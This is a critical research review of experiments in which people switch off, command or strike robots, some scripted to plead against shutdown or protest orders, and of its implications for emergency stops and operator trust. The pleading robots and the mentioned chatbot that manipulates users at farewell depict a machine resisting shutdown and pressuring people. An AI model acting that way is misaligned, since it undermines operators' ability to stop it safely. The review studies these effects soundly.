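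Trouble with the off switch would matter on a real machine, however. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, only 36 managed it at the first attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter. Participants had to hold the button down, because a short press produced a status report instead. Some had encountered a Nao before, but none had switched one off. An emergency stop must work with a single action partly to prevent this kind of difficulty, which is unrelated to how people see the robot.

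In their experiment, Őrsi and colleagues expected supervisors to be less willing than equals to do as the robot asked, because a subordinate usually has less influence than an equal. Of the 35 supervisors, 10 did not switch the robot off at first, compared with 13 of the 38 students who worked with it as equals and 12 of the 33 who only talked to it. These differences could easily be chance, but the groups are also too small to rule out a real effect. The data are consistent with supervisors giving in anywhere from 27 percentage points less often than equals to 16 points more often.

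Being a supervisor seemed to affect the timing. Supervisors who turned the robot off tended to decide faster than the other students who did so, and supervisors who left it on took longer to say so. Őrsi gives averages of 8.8 seconds for the fastest group and 45.2 for the slowest, which was probably the ten supervisors who left the robot on. The researchers suggest that people in charge find it easy to dismiss a request from the robot and hard to accept that it might direct them. This is plausible, but ten people is a small group, and the experimenter timed everyone by hand with a phone. The delay also ended at a different point for each choice. Students who switched the robot off only had to start pressing a button, while the rest had to give up on deciding alone and speak to someone behind a partition. Supervisors might have put that off for longer because they had made all the decisions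 until then.

The faster rejections are encouraging for people who supervise robots. But the delay among participants who held back would be a problem if it also occurred at work, because a person who does not know what to do may spend most of a minute doing nothing before asking for help.

### Pity, surprise and other reasons

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left Nao on to explain themselves in writing. Some gave more than one reason.

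- Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid.
- Six did not want to act against its will.
- Three pointed out that they had been free to choose.
- Two were curious whether it would go on interacting with them.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong.
- One was surprised by what it had said.

The sympathy explanation combines pity for the robot with respect for its will, and people mentioned these two reasons far more often than any others. One 21-year-old man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good human does not want to cause it. Bartneck dismissed such concerns, writing "The robots of today do not care" in a comment on the study in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*.

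These answers are useful but weak evidence of what caused the decision. Participants wrote them afterwards, and someone who had simply frozen might well have taken a reason from the robot's words, which mentioned fear and asked them not to switch it off. A participant could also have been playing along with a character, as Clark and Fischer suggest people do with social robots. That participant would have given much the same answer, because people also say "I felt sorry for him" about characters in films.

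Sympathy for the robot does not explain the delays so well. Participants liked Nao better after the friendly conversation, and those who liked it better reported more stress afterwards. But the longest delays came after the other conversation, and how much people liked the robot did not explain how long they hesitated. So people can feel uncomfortable about switching a robot off without taking longer to do it.

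Horstmann and colleagues think surprise explains the long delays. The impersonal Nao had behaved like a machine for ten minutes and then said it was scared, so participants had to make sense of this before they could act. Participants who had already heard the robot talk about its birthday and favourite weather had less to work out. Curiosity would also cause delays, since someone who hears an unexpected outburst may wait to see what comes next.

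Őrsi and colleagues also found surprise in 51 of their 106 interviews with Hungarian students. Twenty-seven students expressed uncertainty and 26 expressed fear. Six expressed worries like "I was afraid of ruining it", which suggests concern for the equipment. Ten dismissed the robot with remarks like "But it's just a robot."

Refusing and hesitating may therefore have different causes. Someone may leave the robot on out of pity, while someone who waits ten seconds before pressing the button may only have been working out what was going on. No experiment in this series tests this directly, but warning some participants that the robot would object could help test it. If the warning shortened the delay without reducing the number who left the robot on, surprise would explain the delay but not the refusals.

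The reassurance that Őrsi and colleagues gave students doesn't show why any of them hesitated either. They told students that switching the robot off would not harm it, which might have relieved pity but would also have relieved any fear of breaking it. They also said that the original instruction still applied, which would have helped any student who was unsure whether to follow it.

Bartneck and colleagues argued that people took a long time to switch off the iCat because they felt they owed something to a partner that had helped them in the game. They reasoned that this feeling could make people hesitate only if switching the robot off was bad for it, so the hesitation showed that participants regarded the robot as somewhat alive. However, they report no questionnaire results on whether the robot seemed alive, so they had to use the delay itself as evidence for its cause.

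Participants may have hesitated for a simpler reason. From the instructions, they believed that the researchers were developing the iCat's personality and that turning the dial would permanently erase it. Erasing an intelligent, agreeable personality would be a greater loss to the project than erasing a stupid, rude one. People also hesitate before permanently deleting a good photograph, without thinking that it has feelings. The researchers could have separated this reason from concern for the robot by telling half of the participants that a copy of the personality had been saved.

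### Attitudes towards robots and beliefs about minds

Horstmann and colleagues measured participants' attitudes with the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. The plea delayed people with more favourable attitudes, but those with strongly negative attitudes took about as long to switch the robot off with or without it. The researchers reported a similar pattern for people who were keen on technology, but the effect of keenness on how people responded to the plea was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

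Horstmann and colleagues read their results as support for the media equation, the theory that people apply social rules to machines automatically, because a plea that no machine could mean still changed what people did. But an automatic response should not depend so heavily on whether someone likes robots, and 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea tried to switch Nao off anyway. The results fit a weaker version of the theory better, in which a plea encourages a social response but not everyone gives one.

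Őrsi and colleagues' evidence on attitudes is less consistent. In a simple comparison, negative attitudes were about equally common among students who switched the robot off and those who didn't (p = 0.39). In a statistical model that also accounted for tension and comfort during the session, each additional point on the negative-attitude scale multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67. They arrived at this model by starting with a larger one that explained nothing reliably, then trying variants until they found the one that fitted best. This procedure can easily pick up chance patterns.

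They conclude that positive attitudes made students more likely to leave the robot on, although none of their scales of positive attitudes remained in the final model. They also found that students who felt more tension were more likely to leave it on. But students completed the tension scale afterwards, and it included statements such as "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off." Students who had asked the experimenter for guidance and then agreed with that statement were describing their hesitation rather than giving a reason for it.

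*Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (Spatola, 2019) examined people's general beliefs about minds. Dualists hold that the mind is separate from the body. On the computational view, the mind results from processes that a machine might, in principle, also carry out. According to Őrsi and colleagues, a person told Spatola's participants to switch off a Nao robot while it protested. Those who believed that mind and body are separate tended to have more negative attitudes towards robots and were more likely to switch it off.

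This is what the sympathy explanation predicts, since people who are convinced that hardware cannot have a mind have no reason to feel sorry for a robot. It also counts against the idea that social responses to robots have nothing to do with belief. But dualists may also be more religious, and religion may affect how people feel about robots in other ways, for instance by making a talking machine seem distasteful. Őrsi and colleagues add that Spatola reported relationships between variables but no raw counts, so nobody can compare this experiment's refusal rate with the 30% and 33% from the other two.

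If attitudes do matter, they complicate the choice of operators. A company would probably prefer operators who are comfortable with robots, but in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, those were the people who took longer to switch off a robot when it pleaded. The sensible response is to build robots that don't plead rather than to choose operators who dislike robots, because such operators may well be worse at the rest of the job.

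### The plea and the rest of the robot's behaviour

There is good evidence that a plea changes behaviour. It comes mainly from the randomised comparison by Horstmann and colleagues, in which the plea affected both how many people left the robot on and how long the others took to switch it off. The results from Hungary are consistent with this effect but could not establish it alone, because every student heard the plea.

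The evidence on humanlike behaviour in general is much weaker, and the two experiments that varied it disagree. People took longer to switch off the iCat when it was agreeable, but less time to switch off Nao when it told jokes and personal stories. This may be because being agreeable is not quite the same as being personal, and the impersonal Nao was polite, unlike the disagreeable iCat. Participants in the iCat experiment also faced erasing the robot's memory, and their measured delays included the time it spent pleading. Alternatively, the iCat result may owe a good deal to chance, because the experiment had only 38 participants.

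Friendly conversation with Nao made no statistically significant difference to how many people left the robot on (p = 0.24), and people switched it off sooner after such a conversation only when it pleaded to stay on. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) therefore overstates the findings in claiming that being sociable was a disadvantage for Nao.

The 42 people for whom Nao stayed silent at the end provide the clearest test of whether friendly behaviour alone affects the decision to switch it off. About half of them had had a friendly conversation with the robot. All of these people switched it off, taking on average less than a second longer than those who had talked to the impersonal version. The Register notes that the one person who left a silent robot on had talked to the impersonal version. Ten minutes of jokes and shared preferences had no detectable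 effect on people's readiness to switch Nao off when it did not ask them not to. A sample this small could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the effect of the plea.

None of these experiments varied the robot's appearance. The iCat has a face, Nao has a head, arms and legs, and both talked throughout. So the results can't show whether people would find it harder to switch off a humanoid than a box with a loudspeaker that made the same plea. Horstmann and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment with robots that look more or less human and with an ordinary electronic device for comparison. Őrsi and colleagues proposed trying industrial robots. If people found a talking box just as hard to switch off, their reluctance would come from the words alone, and a safety manager would have more reason to worry about what a robot says than about how it looks.

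### Newer studies

There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reviews the research on switching robots off, and the only experiments on pleas it cites are those from 2007, 2018, 2019 and 2024. In its own study, people shut down a robot arm that made no plea. It also lists a 2024 work by E. Sörengård on whether the type of robot and the position of the button influence the decision.

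In a similar experiment with chatbots, described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people talked to an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then sent it a farewell message. A button to end the conversation appeared only after the chatbot replied. The researchers asked participants how the reply had made them feel, including whether they were curious about what the chatbot would say next. Similar questions in a robot experiment could help researchers distinguish people who stay out of curiosity from those who stay out of guilt. The comparison is limited because leaving a conversation does not turn the chatbot off.

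A replication would be useful because the published figures are getting old. Őrsi and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of their students had any personal experience with humanoid robots. People who now talk to machines every day might be less surprised by a robot's plea and hesitate less before switching it off. But they might also find the plea more believable from a machine that can hold a real conversation, and more of them might then leave the robot on.

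### How far the findings carry over to operators

Őrsi sees a safety problem in the long pauses. Some people who work with robots do jobs that could be dangerous to themselves or their surroundings, and unexpected behaviour from the robot could make them freeze for several seconds. Őrsi therefore recommends that robots behave as closely as possible to what people expect in the situation. This advice is sensible, since a pause of even a few seconds would be serious beside a moving robot arm, and the long delays after the impersonal conversation support it.

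The pauses come from young adults, nearly all of them students, who had just met the robot and had no reason to hurry. An operator who hears the same plea at the end of every shift will soon stop being surprised by it. If surprise causes most of the delay, the delay should fade within days, whereas reluctance based on pity might last. Horstmann and colleagues called for research on people who switch a robot off after every session, which would show whether the delay fades.

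The participants who left Nao on also risked nothing by doing so, which made it easy to grant the robot's request. In none of these experiments could leaving the robot on cause even minor damage, such as a spoiled workpiece.

The findings apply most directly to talking robots that people have to switch off in ordinary circumstances, for example in a care home. Őrsi worries that residents with limited mental capacity might listen to a playful robot instead of the staff. The experimenter's reassurance could be worth copying there. Before residents first meet the robot, staff could tell them that switching it off does it no harm and that they may do so whatever it says.

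## Experiments on shutting down, commanding and harming robots, and what hesitation measures

People can feel bad about switching off a robot even if it doesn't plead. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws at a table with a robot arm, an industrial model with no face or voice. While they worked, the arm leaned towards them, scanned the screws and nodded. A hidden person controlled it, but the researcher told the students that the arm was collecting data for its training. After about two minutes, the researcher asked them to press the power switch to "prevent overheating".

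For half of the students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors switched off. The researchers asked the students to describe the experience. After the ordinary power cut, 17 of 20 described the movement negatively, with words such as "dying" or "lifeless". After the folding movement, only 3 of 20 did so, and most of the others said the arm was going to sleep or returning to its place. The difference is 70 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 84), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

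Students also rated the folding arm as more animate (3.09 out of 5, against 2.68), more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05) and more likeable (3.84 against 3.49), although the difference in likeability was borderline. This complicates the sympathy explanation, because the gentle shutdown made the arm seem more alive, which should make people more reluctant to switch it off, but also made switching it off look harmless, which should reduce that reluctance. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because Oberlender and Erel measured how students interpreted the movement, not whether they delayed or refused. Each student pressed the switch only once, before seeing what the arm would do. The overheating story also gave anyone who cared about the arm a good reason to press at once.

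The students may have been unusually likely to see the shutdown as a death. Oberlender and Erel call the sorting task neutral, but they designed the arm's gestures to convey greeting and interest, and checked in a pilot study that people understood them that way. A welding arm that makes no such gestures might seem only to lose power. It might not slump either, since the joints of many industrial arms brake when the power goes off.

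Other evidence suggests that a sudden shutdown can look like harm. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), participants watched someone mistreat a robot. They reported more distress when the robot briefly shut down afterwards than when it reacted emotionally or didn't react at all.

### Protests against a command

A robot could also object to an operator's orders. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, tested whether people give in to its objections more readily when the robot looks human. Participants told a robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. Beforehand, they and that robot had watched a small humanoid Nao put the last can on the red tower and express pride in its work.

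When a participant ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, it objected that the other robot had just built it. At the second order it said that the other robot had worked really hard on it, and at the third it cried "Please, no!" and sobbed. It obeyed the fourth order. Participants needed to knock down only one tower, but they had heard that the more cans fell, the better.

Some participants commanded a second Nao and others a wheeled robot that the researchers had adapted to a similar size. Of the 13 people with the Nao, 4 left the red tower standing, compared with 3 of the 14 with the wheeled robot. This difference could easily be chance, but the groups are so small that a human shape might have raised the share who left the tower standing by as much as 40 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 22. Participants' ratings of how much the robot seemed like a person, rather than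 a computer or a remote-controlled system, did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Briggs and colleagues took this as support for the view that a robot's behaviour matters more than its appearance. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't show it. Both robots protested in the same words, so there was no group without a protest, and failing to detect an effect of appearance doesn't show that behaviour has one. Horstmann and colleagues provide better evidence for behaviour, because their participants all saw the same Nao and a plea had a large effect.

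Six of the seven people who spared the red tower explained why. Five were concerned about the robot's distress or uneasy about forcing it to continue, and the sixth doubted that it would ever obey. An operator might also give up on a command because of this doubt, and someone watching could easily mistake giving up for pity.

Participants who spared the tower did not rate the robot as more of an agent than those who knocked it down. But they believed much less strongly that the robot was supposed to knock it down (3.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.7). Their choice may therefore have depended more on what they thought the task required than on what they thought of the robot's mind, although they answered these questions afterwards and may have been justifying what they did.

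In this experiment, concern for the robot was a reason to stop it sooner. The briefing sheet listed "Stop" among the commands, and a participant who felt sorry for the robot on its way to the tower could give that command.

### Electric shocks and hammers

Refusing to harm a robot might seem a stronger sign of sympathy than refusing to switch it off. Christoph Bartneck, who also ran the iCat experiment, tested this by copying Stanley Milgram's obedience studies from the early 1960s. Milgram asked volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but many volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

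In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) replaced the actor with a robot that could move its face and shake its arms. They told 20 students and employees of a Dutch technical university that it had a new learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. As the voltage rose, the robot moved more violently and said things like "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all 20 went on to 450 volts.

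Researchers disagree about which of Milgram's results to compare this with. Bartneck and colleagues used 40%, while Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues used 65% in *Punishable AI* (2020). The figures come from different versions of Milgram's experiment, of which he ran more than twenty. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the results for each version, including four that differ in how close the learner was to the participant.

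| Position of the learner | Gave 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, without crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, with audible cries | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the volunteer holding the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Robot on the table in front of the participant | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The correct comparison is 40%, because Bartneck and colleagues deliberately copied the version with the learner in the same room. Using 65% instead shrinks the gap from 60 percentage points to 35, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.002).

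However, the two experiments differed in their participants as well as in the learner. Milgram's volunteers were members of the American public four decades earlier, while Bartneck's were people at a technical university who may have doubted that a shock could hurt a robot. Rossmy and colleagues note that participants in another experiment questioned this. So the result shows that people will follow orders to do something that looks painful to a robot, but it's a poor measure of how much less they care about robots than about people.

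The result also shows that pity may have little influence when someone in charge insists. Such obedience is reassuring if a supervisor is telling an operator to stop a robot, but it could also keep the operator from pressing the stop button if the supervisor wants production to continue.

Bartneck and Hu (2008) followed this with a harsher test in *Exploring the abuse of robots*. They gave 25 students a crawling toy robot, the size of a large beetle, that moved towards torchlight. For some students, they set its two light sensors so that it followed the beam well. For others, they made one sensor much weaker, so that the robot kept veering off. After three minutes, a computer always announced that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it could not pass on its "genes" to the next generation.

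Every robot ended up damaged. Students hit the apparently stupid robots about three times as often as the smart ones, but the smart robots were not significantly less damaged. Several students said they disliked hitting the robots, and one called it "inhumane". Almost everyone in the usable videos giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's volunteers had.

The number of blows is hard to interpret. Bartneck and Hu point out that a student who thought the robot was alive might have killed it with one strong blow to spare it suffering, or tapped it repeatedly to do as little damage as possible. Skill with a hammer also affected the number. They had planned to measure hesitation time too, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the students.

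Bartneck and Hu also acknowledge that students may have spared the smart robot because it seemed more expensive. People generally hesitate longer before breaking an expensive object than a cheap one. They suggest that the students might instead have seen the smart robot as "sort of alive", but they present this as speculation and never asked the students about it.

### Saving a robot at the expense of people

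An operator who sends a robot into danger has to weigh the robot against people. In a study published in 2019, Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues gave adults a series of imaginary dilemmas about this choice. A group of injured people would die unless the participant sacrificed one individual, who might be a human, a humanlike robot or an obvious machine. Before deciding, some participants read a story that described the individual as having thoughts and feelings.

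These stories made participants less willing to sacrifice the robot, according to Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019). In LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), Paulus says that attributing feelings to the robot mattered especially. This fits the link Gray and colleagues found between perceived feelings and reluctance to harm. Nijssen later told Innovation Origins that appearance is secondary, although adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human.

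The dilemmas are better evidence of how believing in a robot's feelings affects people's choices than of whether people believe in those feelings. A participant who reads that a robot feels pain can accept this as part of the story, just as they accept that the injured people exist. An operator has no such story about the robot on the shop floor. Saving the robot also meant doing nothing, so people who dislike taking an active part in any sacrifice would have looked more sympathetic to the robot than they were. The choices also had no real consequences, and someone who spares a robot on paper might act quite differently with a colleague bleeding in front of them.

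*Feeling with a robot* (2023) describes an attempt to study empathy without violence or imaginary deaths. Its 180 participants solved a puzzle online by following a robot's movements in a video. Half saw Pepper, a humanoid with a face and arms, and half saw Panda, an industrial arm. The researchers called the robot Charlie and gave it a personal story for half of each group, while the others read a technical description. Afterwards, participants could write in the robot's guestbook, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or simply finish.

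| | Wrote in the guestbook or signed the petition |
|---|---|
| Pepper | 59 of 90 |
| Panda | 52 of 90 |
| Personal description | 57 of 90 |
| Technical description | 54 of 90 |

Neither appearance nor wording made a statistically significant difference to these choices or to the overall empathy score. In an exploratory analysis, participants who were more inclined to anthropomorphize technology in general reported more empathy with the robot, and this tendency explained about 10% of the variation in their scores. In another exploratory analysis, which used only six questions from the empathy scale about recognising and sharing the robot's feelings, Pepper scored higher than Panda. Both results need testing on new participants.

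The experiment was a weak test of wording, because people who read about Charlie did not rate the robot's abilities as significantly more humanlike than other participants did. Signing the petition is also a doubtful sign of empathy, because several people explained that a new sensor would make the robot faster or more useful, a practical reason that would apply to any machine.

Participants in the study rated the industrial arm as more competent (78 out of 100) than Pepper (69). If people trust a robot too much because it seems competent, as the trust explanation suggests, a bare arm could be a greater risk than a humanoid, at least in a technical task. The researchers suggest that Pepper may have raised expectations that a video could not meet.

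### What people were thinking while they hesitated

Researchers often treat the time people take to switch off or strike a robot as a sign of empathy. A 2015 experiment by Kate Darling and colleagues gives some support for this, since people with more empathic concern for others hesitated longer before hitting a small robotic bug. But until recently nobody had systematically asked people what they were thinking during the delay.

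Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, studied 65 adults aged 18 to 83. Participants spent about ten minutes with a Pepper robot, drawing it, watching it pretend to vacuum and play the saxophone, and answering its questions about what to put on a shopping list. After a computer task, the experimenter gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet, explained that this Pepper was designed to break safely, and asked them to give it "one hard hit on the head".

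The experimenter timed how long each participant took to begin standing up after the instruction ended. She then stopped them before they could strike the robot and asked what they had been thinking. Most had hesitated for less than 25 seconds, and only three refused. Their answers included several reasons for delay unrelated to concern for the robot, and many people gave more than one reason.

| What people mentioned | Number out of 65 | Could it also delay an emergency stop? |
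|---|---|---|
| Taking in the unexpected task | 30 | Yes, if the operator doesn't understand what is happening |
| The cost of the robot | 25 | Yes, if they think that a sudden stop could damage it |
| The waste of destroying it | 19 | Hardly, because a stopped robot can start again |
| Surprise at the heavy mallet | 18 | No |
| A feeling of connection with the robot | 16 | Possibly |
| Fear that it would react, for example by screaming or hitting back | 13 | Possibly, if they have to go near it to reach the button |
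| How to do the most damage | 7 | No |

The last reason makes it especially hard to interpret a delay as empathy. Seven people had been planning the most destructive blow, and one took the claim that the robot was shatterproof as a personal challenge. Timing alone wouldn't distinguish them from people who couldn't bear to hurt the robot.

The experimenter's authority made some people more willing to hit Pepper and others more hesitant. Thirty-seven people said they had not wanted to hit the robot but were willing to because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. Others hesitated because they suspected a hidden purpose. Six wondered whether the instruction was a joke, four wondered whether it was a test of their morals, and three thought of Milgram's obedience experiments. Someone could therefore be very reluctant but hesitate only briefly, or hesitate for a long time while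 trying to work out what the experimenter intended.

Concern for the robot was still common. One participant said hitting Pepper would be like hitting a puppy. About half of the participants (33) described Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Only 16 reported a connection with it, so people can see a mind in a robot without feeling close to it. Nine of these 16 mentioned the shopping-list conversation, in which Pepper had only asked questions such as "tea or coffee?" and repeated the answer.

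The interviews can't show how much each reason contributed to the delay, so the higher count for cost (25, against 16 for connection) doesn't mean that cost mattered more. Someone who mentioned both cost and friendship may have spent two seconds on one and ten on the other, or may have thought of the friendship only when the experimenter asked about emotions. One researcher categorized almost all of the answers, and a second checked only six interviews.

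### Which findings depend on hesitation time

The interviews cast the most doubt on conclusions drawn from a single average delay, such as the one from the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, which had no comparison group without a plea. Its students may have delayed because they were taking in the task or worrying about the equipment, as Riddoch and Cross's participants were.

Differences between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, the robot's cost and the experimenter's instruction were the same whether or not the robot pleaded, so it is still reasonable to conclude that the plea caused the extra delay. The interviews weaken only the further claim that participants delayed out of sympathy.

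The same applies to the iCat experiment, which Riddoch and Cross criticise for treating the delay as a sign that the robot seemed alive. They note that Bartneck and Hu later conceded the point.

A virtual version of Milgram's experiment suggests that hesitation time can still reflect a social response. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, asked 34 people to give shocks to a computer-generated woman. All 34 knew she wasn't real. Of the participants, 23 could see and hear her protest, while the other 11 received only her answers, as text. The rules required them all to treat silence as a wrong answer and give a shock.

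When she failed to answer near the end, people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds for the text group. Fear of breaking expensive equipment can't explain this difference, and both groups had the same experimenter and the same rule. Eight of the people who could see her read the question out again, some perhaps hoping that she would answer and avoid the shock. Some of the wait may have been the pause people normally leave for a person who seems about to speak. But the group that waited longer was also more uneasy, since 12 of the 23 people who could see her said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with 1 of the 11 in the text group.

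Several other findings don't depend on timing. Oberlender and Erel's students described the collapsing arm as dying whether they had pressed the switch quickly or slowly. Most of the people who explained why they chose to leave Nao on or spare the red tower mentioned the robot's feelings or wishes. People gave these explanations afterwards, which weakens them as evidence, but they are more direct evidence of sympathy than hesitation time.

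For workplace safety, reasons for hesitating that are unrelated to sympathy may matter more. An operator who has never seen a robot fail in a particular way will need time to understand what is happening, and one who thinks an emergency stop could wreck an expensive gearbox may look for a gentler way to halt the arm. Both can happen even when nobody sees the machine as having a mind. Practice with the stop button and clear information about what it does to the hardware should reduce these delays.

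Riddoch and Cross recommend measuring how quickly each person generally takes in a task, which would help future experiments distinguish slow processing from sympathy as a cause of hesitation.

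## Experiments on trust, attention and intervention in work tasks

In the 1980s, researchers timed how quickly people stopped an industrial robot that moved unexpectedly. These experiments are closer to an emergency stop than the switch-off studies are, because participants had to halt a moving arm. The results show how long people normally take to react and how much harm even a short extra delay could do. They can't show whether anthropomorphism makes anyone slower, because the robots had no eyes, names or voices.

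### How far an arm travels before someone stops it

In *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* (1988), nine men aged 20 to 30 watched a General Electric industrial robot and pressed a button when its arm moved unexpectedly. None of them programmed or maintained robots for a living. The researchers recorded how far the arm travelled past its expected stopping point before the participant pressed the button (the overrun distance) and how often participants missed a movement they should have noticed.

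They were concerned that a robot could trap a technician against a fixed object and crush them. Etherton (1982) had considered the same danger in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* and emphasised the speed of the arm. If we ignore the arm's braking time, the overrun distance is speed multiplied by reaction time. At 250 millimetres per second, the top speed for programming by hand, each second of delay adds 25 centimetres.

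Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) give average results from a similar pilot experiment in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*. Nine men watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times in each trial, and hit a button on the three occasions when it went too far. At 250 millimetres per second, they took about 0.31 seconds to react. The arm overran by 6 centimetres at 150 millimetres per second, roughly 7.5 at 250 and 10.9 at 450. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the men reacted sooner to faster movements.

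These conditions were nearly ideal, because the men knew that the arm would sometimes overrun, had practised stopping it and had nothing else to do. In an earlier Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues describe, participants pressed a button to make the robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button. A participant two standard deviations slower than average would have taken 1.42 seconds.

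The Japanese researchers suggested that a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot. At their recommended speed of 140 millimetres per second, the arm would travel 19.8 centimetres before the slow participant stopped it, just missing the programmer. At 250 millimetres per second, it would travel 35.5 centimetres and hit the programmer. Helander and colleagues called the limit of 250 millimetres per second "clearly arbitrary".

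Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested what makes people slower, with five students and four industrial workers. The robot arm travelled further when participants were doing a more demanding task at the same time, when the light was very dim, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a maximum robot speed of 170 millimetres per second for people working near robots without dead-man switches, the older name for enabling devices.

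Moving the hand takes little of the time needed to stop a robot. In Collins's *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (1989), twelve men needed an average of 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to move a hand to the button and press it, depending on the button's size and position. The timer started when they lifted their fingers from a touch pad, so these times exclude noticing the fault and deciding to act. If anthropomorphism delays a stop, it probably does so mainly in those two stages.

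### Why the delay after a plea doesn't convert into distance

In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people took an average of 5.3 seconds longer to switch off Nao when it pleaded with them. If people hesitated just as long in front of a robot arm moving at 25 centimetres per second, it would travel another 132.5 centimetres, more than the full reach of some arms, but there are good reasons to doubt that they would hesitate that long.

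| Situation | Time | Travel at 250 mm per second |
|---|---|---|
| Practised participants expecting an overrun | 0.31 seconds | 8 cm |
| Participants surprised by the robot's movement, average | 0.53 seconds | 13 cm |
| The same, two standard deviations slower | 1.42 seconds | 36 cm |
| Switching off a silent Nao, average | 4.7 seconds | 118 cm (hypothetical) |
| Switching off a pleading Nao, average | 10.0 seconds | 250 cm (hypothetical) |

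Even people who heard no plea took 4.7 seconds to switch Nao off, about fifteen times as long as Helander's participants took to stop the arm. But the people switching off Nao had no reason to hurry, and it's hard to believe they would have let an arm travel more than a metre towards someone before doing anything.

The overrun time also includes the time people need to notice the fault, whereas Horstmann's timing started only after the plea. A factory arm is also unlikely to plead when it goes wrong.

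A longer delay does not always mean a longer overrun. An arm that starts 25 centimetres from a programmer's face reaches it in one second, and after that the operator is responding to an injury. To learn how much anthropomorphism adds to the time an operator takes to stop a robot, researchers would have to measure the delay in tenths of a second, while the arm is moving towards something.

### How trust or sympathy could change the decision to stop

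Helander and colleagues also proposed a mathematical model of the decision to press the button. It draws on signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether they have noticed a real signal or only noise. Here the signal is a dangerous movement and the noise is the robot's normal movement. The operator compares how well what they see fits each possibility. They should press the button when the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold, β:

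β = ((1 − p) / p) × g

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous. The other term, g, compares what is at stake when the movement is safe with what is at stake when it is dangerous:

g = (value of letting a safe movement continue + cost of stopping it) / (value of stopping a dangerous movement + cost of missing it)

Suppose that one movement in a hundred is dangerous and that g is 1/1,000 because much more is at stake in the dangerous case. The threshold is 99/1,000, or about 0.1, so the operator should press the button even when the movement fits normal operation nearly ten times better than it fits a fault. Now suppose that the operator trusts the robot and believes that only one movement in a thousand is dangerous. The same rule now gives a threshold of about 1, so the operator needs ten times as much evidence before stopping the robot. They wait until the movement looks at least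 as much like a fault as like normal operation.

Sympathy would affect a different term in the formula, g. An operator who feels that stopping hurts the robot would consider it worse to stop a safe movement, which raises g and therefore the threshold. Pressure from a supervisor has the same effect. Helander and colleagues warn that workers who feel pressed to keep the production line moving may set their threshold too high. An experiment would therefore have to separate sympathy from worry about output, because the model can't be used to distinguish them.

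A humanlike face could also delay the stop without changing the operator's threshold for intervening, if it draws their eyes away from the arm and makes dangerous movements harder to notice.

The model probably overestimates the effect of these beliefs. Helander and colleagues note that people usually choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends. The model was also a proposal for future research, since their pilot varied only the speed of the arm.

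### Whether humanlike cobots are trusted more

The trust explanation requires people to see a humanlike robot as more competent. Roesler and Onnasch (2020) tested this in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* with 44 people, mostly students, and Sawyer, a one-armed cobot with a screen. For half, the screen showed moving eyes, and the instructions introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom. For the rest, the screen showed the manufacturer's logo, and the instructions described the robot as a tool, with technical specifications.

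Sawyer pretended to scan boxes of Lego bricks for mistakes, then handed them to participants, who assembled the bricks and checked the result. The bricks stood in for circuit-board parts. The first eight boxes were correct, but two of the next eight contained a brick of the wrong colour.

Participants rated the robot with eyes and a name as less reliable than the plain one, at 74 out of 100 compared with 83. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 17 points. They also tended to trust it less, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The trust explanation predicts the opposite. If people watch a robot more closely when they trust it less, lower trust would also be a mild advantage for safety.

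However, participants didn't rate Sawyer as significantly more humanlike when it had eyes and the name "Tom". Its average score on the Godspeed scale was 1.92 out of 5, compared with 1.74 for the plain robot. The experiment therefore tested the effects of anthropomorphic design rather than the effects of anthropomorphism itself.

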